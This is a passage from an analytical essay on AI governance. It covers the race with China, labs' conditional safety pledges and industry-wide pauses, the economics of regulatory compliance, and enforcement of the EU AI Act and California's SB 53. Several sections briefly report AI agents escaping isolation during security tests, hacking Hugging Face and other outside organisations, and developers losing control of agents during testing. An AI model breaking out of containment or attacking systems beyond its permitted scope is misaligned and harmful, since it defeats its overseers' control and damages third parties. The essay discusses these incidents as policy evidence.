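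China could also overtake the United States without trying to win a race. DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's o1 without a government program like the Manhattan Project. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument does undermine the prediction that, if the United States slowed down, a Chinese government eager to exploit the delay would win. Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that the race is not worth running.

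Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story a "dangerous fiction" because believing it could make it true. There is a little evidence of this from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that the new American AI plan, whose first line refers to a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it suggests that what a rival does about safety depends partly on what the United States says and does.

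### Security without safeguards

For the third assumption, Abiri borrows a timetable from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who described the dangers of AI to the Senate in 2023. Abiri worries about fake news and cyberattacks in the near term, biological weapons within three years, and AGI after that.

His remedies for fakes show how a rule can work even when the attacker ignores it. He wants tamper-evident records that stay attached to a photograph from the camera to the reader's screen, and he would make platforms pay for foreseeable harm and explain how they promote content. A newspaper can certify its real photographs even though a Russian intelligence unit will not label its forgeries, and a platform with assets to lose has reason to obey. He argues that these measures need the force of law because the big AI companies voluntarily promised such tools in 2023, then introduced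 them sporadically or not at all.

The same reasoning applies to some rules on biology. A law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders can work even if a would-be terrorist ignores it, as long as the sellers comply. This reasoning works less well for AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, because nobody can recall them and users can remove the safeguards. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that Chinese companies now set the standard for open models, so an American law against releasing dangerous weights would not stop an American criminal from downloading Chinese ones.

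Abiri argues that a race to build AGI without safeguards would arm the authoritarian states it was meant to beat, because they can steal or modify a system that someone else built. He is responding to the claim that democracies must build AGI first so that it has good values. His argument is a good reason to guard model weights closely, which takes time and money. It is a less persuasive reason to slow down, because a leader that guards its weights well can stay ahead of a state that tries to steal them.

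He also considers the objection that strict rules would deny researchers access to the most advanced models, which they need to study to learn how to make them safe. He answers that researchers already have full access to today's models and still cannot stop them from deceiving people. This doesn't show that access is unnecessary, since it can be necessary without being enough. He is more convincing when he says that compulsory testing and staged release would give safety researchers more opportunities than they have now.

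Rendall and colleagues argue that nobody wins if people lose control of AI. The leader shares that risk with everyone else, so dropping its own safeguards increases the danger to itself. Rendall and colleagues also recommend that the United States improve AI safety both alone and in cooperation with others, which raises the question of how far restraint serves a state's own interest when its rivals refuse to join.

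### Whether strict rules can hold when capabilities spread

Abiri's evidence that leads are short creates a problem for the rules he favours. If rivals can reproduce a capability within months, a strict rule in one country can delay a danger but not prevent it. He proposes international coordination, but he also describes how the great powers have avoided binding limits. He says that a promise to meet again was the only binding commitment in the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

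How much a single country can achieve depends on where the followers get their capabilities. If they mostly copy the leader, by downloading its models, stealing its weights or hiring its staff, then a rule that makes the leader guard its weights and publish less will slow non-compliant actors too. If they make their own discoveries, the rule slows only those who obey it. Most of the routes Abiri describes involve copying. DeepSeek is a mixed case, because it built on others' work but found its own ways to train a model cheaply on weaker chips.

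Diffusion is therefore a reason for strict rules on security and release, and against a unilateral cap on model capability. A cap would work only until an outsider built a more capable model. A rule on release can be worth having even if an equivalent model appears elsewhere three months later, provided people make use of the delay. For instance, if a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer could delay release to give software companies time to fix their products.

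## The case for rules that depend on what others do

If a country caps its AI models and a rival exceeds the cap, the country has weakened itself without removing the danger. Advocates of light rules say the cap was too strict. Others say the problem was that only one side obeyed it, and that a milder one-sided cap would have had the same problem.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies took roughly this position in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Among them were Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

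A rule that binds every serious competitor at once keeps them in the same order. If three companies are eight weeks apart and each must spend six weeks on extra tests, they still finish eight weeks apart. If only the leader does the same six weeks of tests, its lead falls to two weeks.

A common rule can also demand less of each member. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of the most powerful models guard them against the strongest plausible thief who does not belong to an industry-wide safety regime. Developers in the regime would not have to guard against one another, so if Chinese laboratories joined, an American company might need less security than it does now.

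A conditional rule is one whose requirements depend on what others do. A single company or country can adopt one without anyone else's consent, which avoids the difficulty of getting everyone to join. The rule may relax when a rival is careless or tighten when rivals are careful, so whoever adopts it needs to know what rivals are doing. Several AI companies have put such rules into their safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies that set out which dangerous abilities the companies test for and what precautions they will take.

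### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI considers what it would do if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If it could "rigorously confirm" that this had happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires in that area. It set three conditions:

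- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

OpenAI was blunter when it announced the framework, writing that "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line within a day.

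The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause is sound for some kinds of misuse, because a terrorist who can already get help from one company's model gains little when a second company's model offers the same help. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents. If each careless laboratory has a 1% chance of losing control of a model in a given year, the chance that at least one of two such laboratories will do so is almost 2%. The clause also covers self-improvement, where OpenAI's worries include losing control of the system. The condition about overall risk ought to rule out an adjustment there, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

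A rival's conduct can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI did not attach the three conditions to that judgement, so a careless competitor could make an OpenAI release look more acceptable without OpenAI invoking the marginal-risk clause.

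OpenAI was still applying this framework in September 2026, when it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). It had promised a revision in August. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies' safety proposals, says OpenAI published a new framework on 18 November for managing safety throughout a frontier model's life.

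### How Anthropic changed its promise

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic made a simpler promise than it does now. It undertook not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. However, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones.

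In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the careful one would no longer be able to study how to make AI safe. The Foresight Institute made a similar argument about countries in 2000. Kaplan told Time, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

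The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will not commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone, but an appendix sets out three situations in which rivals' conduct would raise its own obligations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
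- **All its competitors are careful.** If every rival with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better precaution.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

Unlike OpenAI's clause, which sets out when the company may do less, these promises set out when Anthropic must do more. But they don't cover the case that worries people most, in which several companies have very powerful models at about the same time and one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause then, but it doesn't promise to delay. Its promise for when it is ahead may not often apply either. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that American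 AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The commitments to delay also depend on how Anthropic defines "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that steady or slowing progress would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The commitments may therefore begin to apply later.

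Google DeepMind took a similar position in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025. It recommended its precautions for the industry as a whole, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on other organisations adopting similar ones. This is vaguer than either rival's version, because DeepMind did not say how many others would have to join or what it would do if they refused.

### Whether the least careful company sets the standard

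The main objection to clauses like OpenAI's is that they let the least careful competitor set the standard. Suppose four companies have good safeguards and a fifth releases a dangerous model with almost none. If all four have OpenAI's clause, each may be able to cut its safeguards to just above the fifth company's level, but no lower. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable", and a company that wants to release a model has a motive to decide that they are not.

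Anthropic's rewrite raised a related worry about promises in general. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

Defenders can reply that an unconditional promise means little if the company will drop it when it becomes expensive. A clause written in advance at least makes the company meet some conditions and admit publicly what it is doing. It might also deter a rival from weakening its safeguards to get ahead, since the others could do the same and remove the advantage. OpenAI's clause is probably too slow to deter a rival, because it applies only after the rival has released its model and OpenAI has confirmed the facts. By then, the rival may have benefited for months.

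The reply works better for clauses that make rules stricter. Anthropic has promised to be careful if its rivals are, so each rival has a reason to show that it is careful. Nobody can use that promise to justify a lower standard, but a single careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from it.

Companies also seem able to hold back more than Kaplan's remark suggests. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these decisions to Astra's apparent hacking ability and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's models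 had escaped their isolation during a security test and compromised Hugging Face's systems. In November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

Neither company made its slowdown conditional on what its rivals did. Both delays were short, and OpenAI's followed an embarrassing accident, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would hold back for a year. But they show that a company can hold back for some weeks without an agreement.

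### A speed limit for the whole industry

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, also proposed principles for a law that would bind AI developers in general. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. He would also block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

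The plan also addresses Amodei's fear of a loop in which each model builds its successor without human involvement. InfoQ reports that he proposed a compulsory wait, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Regulators could extend the wait. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

Amodei thus wants everyone to wait four to six times as long as Anthropic will accept waiting alone. This gives a rough idea of how much stricter a rule a company may accept if its competitors must follow it too, though proposing a law burdens a company much less than obeying one.

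A common rule also needs a measure that every company calculates the same way. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A cap could then forbid models that predict text too well. Perplexity is easy to compute, but later training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a developer might comply with the cap and still build something dangerous. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it hard to pace the technology at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on how.

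Some people suspect that the companies want common rules for selfish reasons. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal for shared standards, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. One commenter quoted by InfoQ complained that OpenAI wanted the whole industry to slow down so that its models would look less bad. Another accused both companies of avoiding competition with Google, open-source developers and China until they became federally protected monopolies. The remarks are anonymous, but the suspicion is reasonable, because a freeze most benefits whoever is ahead when it begins, and large companies can pay for compliance more easily than small ones.

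A rule common to all American companies can still be unilateral restraint by the United States, so a fully common rule has to include China. Amodei rejects a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A 90-day wait would use up some of that lead, perhaps more with each generation of models. The loss would be less than 90 days, because people and older models could keep working on the next system.

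### Paying the laggard to stay out

China would want something in return. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The laggard forgoes a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other knowledge that the laggard values. Most members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for, among other things, help with peaceful nuclear energy.

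For such a pact to hold, each side must prefer it to the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to the laggard and that it has a one in ten chance of winning. If we ignore the expense and danger of racing, staying in the race is worth 10 to the laggard, so the leader can persuade it to stop by sharing knowledge worth a little more than 10. If the laggard's chance is four in ten, the leader must share knowledge worth more than 40. The leader can therefore share less with a laggard that is far behind than with one that is close. The leader gains because it no longer has to cut corners to stay in front, and because a careless rival has stopped taking risks that could harm them both.

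The pact also depends on the laggard not taking the knowledge and carrying on in secret. If the shared knowledge raises its chance of winning from one in ten to three in ten, cheating becomes much more attractive than racing was before the pact. India, which never joined the treaty, showed the danger in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The leader can reduce the temptation by sharing only knowledge that does not help with the forbidden technology. It can also share the knowledge gradually, so that a laggard caught cheating loses the rest.

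This bargain suits AI poorly. If China is less than a year behind, it will demand a lot in return for leaving the race. Knowledge for one use is also hard to separate from knowledge for others, because much of what helps a laboratory build a better medical model would help it build a better model of any kind. The leader could instead share what its models produce, such as new drugs or battery designs, and keep its methods for building models to itself.

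### An international halt

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, proposed a stricter common rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone, including its own members, from building superintelligence. Members would limit the computation anyone may use to train a model, and would track AI chips to enforce the limit. They would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could still use today's AI.

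Under the plan, members would keep AI chips from states that refused to join, and could take protective measures against a state whose AI project endangered the rest. Withholding chips might work against a country that has to import them. It would work much less well against China, which makes its own, and hardly at all against the United States, so the coalition has to start with those two.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and that technical progress could undermine it. If researchers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, a limit on computation will allow models it was meant to prevent. They therefore want to restrict research as well, but inspectors would find ideas much harder to track than warehouses full of chips. Amodei, who wants to slow AI down, still calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible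 and undesirable".

### Five questions that divide the three views

Supporters of light rules, of strict rules and of common or conditional rules disagree about values to some extent, but much of their disagreement is about facts:

1. **Do people obey a rule less as it becomes stricter?** The case for light rules assumes that they do, at least beyond some point. If compliance depends mainly on enforcement, a government can keep a strict rule and enforce it better.
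2. **How much does a strict rule cost the firms and countries that obey it?** If the cost is small, a country can afford to restrain itself alone. If it is large, the case for light rules and the case for common ones both become stronger.
3. **Have states that broke arms agreements gained a military advantage?** Drexler and Reynolds feared that a country which obeyed a ban would be at the mercy of one that did not. States have cheated on several treaties, so there is a record to check.
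4. **Does total risk rise or fall when only some actors obey?** Supporters of strict rules think that partial obedience usually helps, because fewer developers take risks. Their opponents think that it hands the technology to the most dangerous ones.
5. **Can anyone detect rule-breakers and put them at a disadvantage?** A common rule is little better than unilateral restraint if its members can cheat unnoticed, and a conditional rule is useless to an actor that cannot tell what its rivals are doing.

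## Whether stricter rules lead to less compliance

Economists who study pollution control usually assume that a firm treats a fine like any other business cost. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, sets out the basic model, in which a firm obeys a rule if the cost of obeying, c, is no more than the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the chance of an inspection, p, times the fine, D, so the firm obeys when c ≤ p × D. With a fine of 40 and a one in ten chance of inspection, for example, a firm will spend up to 4 on obeying.

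A stricter rule raises c and leaves p and D unchanged, so the number of firms that obey either falls or stays the same. More inspections and larger fines have the opposite effect. In this model, the compliance claim in the Foresight guidelines is therefore correct if the government tightens the rule without changing enforcement.

### A hundred firms under one rule

Suppose a safety rule applies to 100 firms, and each unit of stringency costs half of them 1 and the other half 2. A firm that breaks the rule adds nothing to safety, so total safety is the number of firms that obey multiplied by the stringency of the rule.

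| Stringency | Firms that obey (expected penalty 4) | Total safety | Firms that obey (expected penalty 8) | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 250 |

If the expected penalty is 4, firms obey only when obeying costs them 4 or less. At stringency 2, obeying costs the high-cost firms exactly 4, so they still comply. At stringency 3, it would cost them 6, so they stop, and total safety falls from 200 to 150. At stringency 4, obeying costs the low-cost firms 4, so they still comply, and total safety returns to 200. At stringency 5, no firm complies.

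Tightening the rule backfires twice in this example, but the step from 3 to 4 raises safety without causing any firm to stop complying. A regulator who doesn't know the firms' costs can't tell in advance whether a stricter rule will help or backfire. If one careless firm can cause a disaster, 100 mildly careful firms are safer than 50 very careful ones and 50 that do nothing, even though both add up to 200.

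Now suppose the government doubles the number of inspections, which doubles the expected penalty to 8. Every firm then obeys the rule at stringency 4, which half of them ignored when enforcement was weaker. Total safety is 400, twice the best result possible with the original number of inspections.

Stricter rules need more inspections, however, and inspections cost money. In Immordino and Pagano's model (*Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, 2003), the chance of detection must equal the cost of obeying divided by the largest possible fine. With a fine of 40, a rule that costs a firm 8 needs a 20% chance of detection. A rule that costs 40 needs inspectors to catch every violator, and no amount of inspection is enough for a rule that costs more.

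The largest possible fine therefore limits how strict a rule can usefully be, at least when fines are the only reason to obey. Heyes gives several reasons why fines stay low. Statutes often cap them, and very large fines that regulators rarely impose can look capricious. A firm also can't pay more than it owns, and some American corporations have put their most hazardous work into subsidiaries with few assets.

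### Fixed fines, rising fines and lawyers

In 1979, W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser advised an agency that can't afford full enforcement to choose, in most circumstances, a milder standard than it would if everyone obeyed. Their advice is probably the best theoretical support for the drafters' view that rules should stay within what people will accept.

Ten years later, Carol Jones replied in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (1989) that the advice depends on how the penalty varies with the size of the breach. Viscusi and Zeckhauser had assumed a lump-sum fine, which is the same for a small breach as for a large one. Under such a fine, a firm that has decided to break the rule has no reason to make any effort, which is why the violators in the example above do nothing.

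If the fine grows with the size of the violation, a stricter rule can make a firm safer even when the firm never complies. Suppose a firm's spending on safety is the square of the level it provides, and its expected fine is the square of its shortfall from the standard. If the standard is 4, the firm's cheapest choice is a level of 2, which costs it 4 in safety measures and 4 in expected fines. Full compliance would cost 16. If the standard rises to 6, the firm raises its level to 3, but the compliance rate stays at zero.

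A stricter standard makes violators provide more safety only if the fine rises faster than the shortfall. If the fine is proportional, such as 10 for each unit short, a violator provides the same level of safety however strict the standard is. Jones reviewed American practice and found many kinds of variable penalty. She concluded that, under the inspection and penalty policies in recent environmental statutes, agencies should make up for weak enforcement by setting stricter standards, the opposite of what Viscusi and Zeckhauser advised.

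Both sides assume that a firm pays the fine it owes. In 1989 the economist John Kambhu asked what happens when the firm can hire lawyers to reduce the fine. In the paper's subtitle, he in effect warned that a regulator who raises standards will face the firm's lawyers. The worry was realistic, since William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that four out of five of his decisions ended up in court.

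An invented example shows how Kambhu's result arises. A firm expects a fine of 2 for each unit of safety by which it falls short of the standard. The first unit costs the firm 0.5, the second 1.5, the third 2.5, and so on. A lawyer can halve the firm's total fine for a fee of 3.

- **Standard of 4.** Without the lawyer, the firm buys two units of safety for 2 and pays a fine of 4, which makes 6. With the lawyer, each missing unit costs it only 1, so it buys one unit for 0.5, pays a fine of 3 and a fee of 3, and spends 6.5. It does without the lawyer and provides two units.
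- **Standard of 6.** Without the lawyer, it would pay 2 for safety and 8 in fines, which makes 10. With the lawyer, it pays 0.5 for safety, 5 in fines and the fee of 3, which makes 8.5. It hires the lawyer and provides one unit.

Raising the standard has halved the firm's safety because a stricter standard makes the fine larger, which makes a lawyer worth hiring, and a firm with a lawyer has less reason to be safe. Heyes stresses that this perverse result depends on Kambhu's particular assumptions, and that in general the effect could go either way. But the mechanism is plausible wherever a rich company faces a vague rule, and in a similar model by Nowell and Shogren (1994), even a higher fine can increase illegal dumping.

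### Firms that obey despite low fines

Firms obey much more than the basic model predicts. In an average year, officials in Connecticut recorded about 800 violations of pollution rules, imposed penalties in 21 cases and collected an average of $221 in each. That comes to less than $6 per known violation. Yet firms complied most of the time. Cohen (1998), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*, reports an average compliance rate of 75% in the American pulp and paper industry between 1982 and 1985.

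Some of this compliance may not be real, because regulators usually count a factory as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. When government auditors checked in 1979, many factories with a clean record turned out to be violators, though surveys by Heyes and Cohen disagree about how many. Heyes says that only 3% of the supposedly compliant sources really were, while Cohen gives 200 out of 921, or 22%. The compliance rate also depends on how it is measured. One early American study found that 65% of industrial sources broke air pollution limits at some point, but that they were in violation only 11% of the time.

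Still, much of the compliance seems to be real. In 1988 Winston Harrington explained it with a model in which the regulator sorts firms by their record. A firm with a good record pays nothing for a first offence but moves to a watch list, where a second offence brings the maximum fine. By obeying the rules, a firm on the list avoids the fine and can earn its way back to gentler treatment. The regulator collects very little in fines but gets more compliance than the fines alone would produce.

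Heyes and Rickman (1999) describe another way to get more compliance from a small fine. Suppose a firm must obey two rules, each of which costs 15 to follow, and the fine for breaking either is 10. The firm will break both and pay 20. If the regulator offers to overlook one breach in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm will accept, because 15 is less than 20, and compliance will rise from zero to half. So when firms visibly break a rule that looks too strict, the regulator may be overlooking those breaches in exchange for compliance with another rule.

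Firms have other reasons to obey. Cohen cites survey evidence that small producers of hazardous waste greatly overestimate their chance of a government inspection. Some managers care about their company's reputation, and others think that obeying the law is right. These factors should make compliance less sensitive to strictness than the basic model implies. However, Heyes also reports an argument by John Scholz that people are more likely to comply when those around them do. If that is right, a rule strict enough to make a few firms stop complying may lead many more to stop, including some that could easily have afforded to comply.

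### Used oil and oil tankers

There are fewer empirical studies of stricter rules than models. One study that Cohen cites, by Hilary Sigman (1998), supports the critics. Sigman estimated that banning the legal disposal of used oil and requiring people to reuse or recycle it would significantly increase illegal dumping, which does more harm than the legal disposal it replaces. Used oil is close to the worst case for a strict rule because many garages and motorists have some and anyone can pour it down a drain at night. Nowell and Shogren's model has a similar implication, that making legal disposal cheaper reliably reduces illegal disposal.

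The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found nearly the reverse in oil shipping. In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), he compared two international rules on the oil that tankers released when they cleaned their tanks. The older rule limited how much oil a ship could discharge, and crews often ignored it. The later rule required owners to fit equipment, including separate tanks for ballast water. Almost all owners complied, even though the equipment was expensive and brought them little benefit.

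Mitchell attributed the difference to how easily others could check compliance. Nobody could watch a tanker in mid-ocean, but an inspector in port could see whether it had the right tanks, and builders and insurers had their own reasons to insist on them. The two rules differed in kind as well as in cost, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strictness. It does show that a government can sometimes get more compliance with a stricter rule if it also changes the type of requirement.

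Comparing compliance across countries could also miss a real effect of strictness, because governments may set stricter rules where they can enforce them. Immordino and Pagano found that environmental standards are stricter in richer countries and laxer where officials are more corrupt. They interpret this as a sign that governments set standards to suit the enforcement they can manage. But richer voters may also simply want cleaner air. If governments do set standards this way, strict rules will tend to exist where enforcement is good, and people may obey them just as well as mild ones.

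### Treaties that ask for little

The same difficulty is central to a debate about states. In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time social and economic change takes. They thought sanctions were costly and seldom worked, and preferred to manage compliance by making states' conduct more transparent, helping weaker states and settling disputes over what a treaty means.

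George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance is high and enforcement rare, but argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that most treaties ask states to do little more than they would have done anyway. If a country planned to build 100 missiles and signs a treaty that allows 110, its compliance doesn't show that the treaty changed its behaviour. A limit of 50 would tempt it to cheat, and the temptation would grow if its rival kept to the limit. They defined a treaty's "depth" as the difference between what it requires and what a state would otherwise do, and argued that deeper treaties need stronger punishment to survive.

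Depth is nearly the same as stringency, so this is a more careful version of the claim that stricter rules lead to less compliance. It predicts that strict treaties will fail if nobody enforces them. The biological weapons treaty, a total ban without inspections, fits that prediction well. Downs and his colleagues saw this as a reason to strengthen enforcement where deep cooperation is worth having, but the Foresight drafters, citing the same treaty, argued for milder rules.

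One weakness of their argument is that depth is hard to measure, because a researcher has to know what a state would have done without the treaty, and governments seldom reveal this. The Chayeses could also reply that some breaches aren't caused by temptation. A poor country that can't afford inspectors may fail to carry out even a shallow treaty, and threatening it with sanctions won't help it pay for them.

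### The EU AI Act

AI companies now face rules that differ greatly in strictness, and several companies are subject to all of them. The European Union's AI Act is the strictest of the three sets of rules compared here. Among other things, it requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime it offered companies a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company can sign the code or show another way that it meets the same obligations. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that the copyright provisions went too far.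 Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta broke no rules by refusing to sign the code, because the code is voluntary, and the Act still applies to Meta. xAI signed the safety chapter and rejected the others, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that companies resist strict safety rules in particular.

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million.

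The chance of detection is harder to judge. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, still moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies to have their paperwork ready.

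*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. It isn't clear that either company broke the EU's AI Act, which may not cover a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The enforcement steps known so far are questions and investigations, not fines.

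Governments have missed more of the Act's deadlines than companies are known to have missed. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The report adds that the EU has postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other laws already regulate. The same amendment also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child abuse.

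### California's SB 53

California's law began as a stricter safety-testing bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. A year later he signed SB 53, which is much narrower. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened even this version after lobbying by the technology industry.

Since the start of 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce serious risks. They write the framework themselves, and the state checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this as a way to gather evidence for later policy while leaving the technical choices to the companies that know most about them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules.

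Within nine months a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI published the required framework in May, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

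The watchdog, the nonprofit Midas Project, was especially concerned about loss of control. OpenAI did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says includes no assessment of that danger. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied, and that the new document explains how its existing practices meet the legal requirements.

If the accusation is right, OpenAI ignored a rule it had written for itself a few weeks earlier. OpenAI could have promised less, so it is hard to call the rule too strict. Publishing twelve tiers for three models would also have taken little work. The tiers might still have been burdensome, because each one commits the company to particular precautions, and a high tier could have delayed a release.

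The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. If following its framework would cost a company $5 million, a single fine would be cheaper than complying, even if the state were certain to find out. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fine, so The Midas Project can't. By contrast, several American environmental laws let private groups sue polluters directly, and Heyes notes that such suits became a major part of the enforcement of the Clean Water Act.

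SB 53 also did not require a report on the year's most prominent accident, the attack on Hugging Face, which California officials said fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first one.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, went after OpenAI anyway. His office opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, as announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November it sued. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and does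 not mention SB 53. (The unfair-competition law does let the state rely on breaches of other statutes.)

Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses it of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, OpenAI has been putting its effort into resisting the regulator, as Kambhu's firm does. The suit also means that a careless developer in California risks more than SB 53's modest fines.

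### The White House Accord

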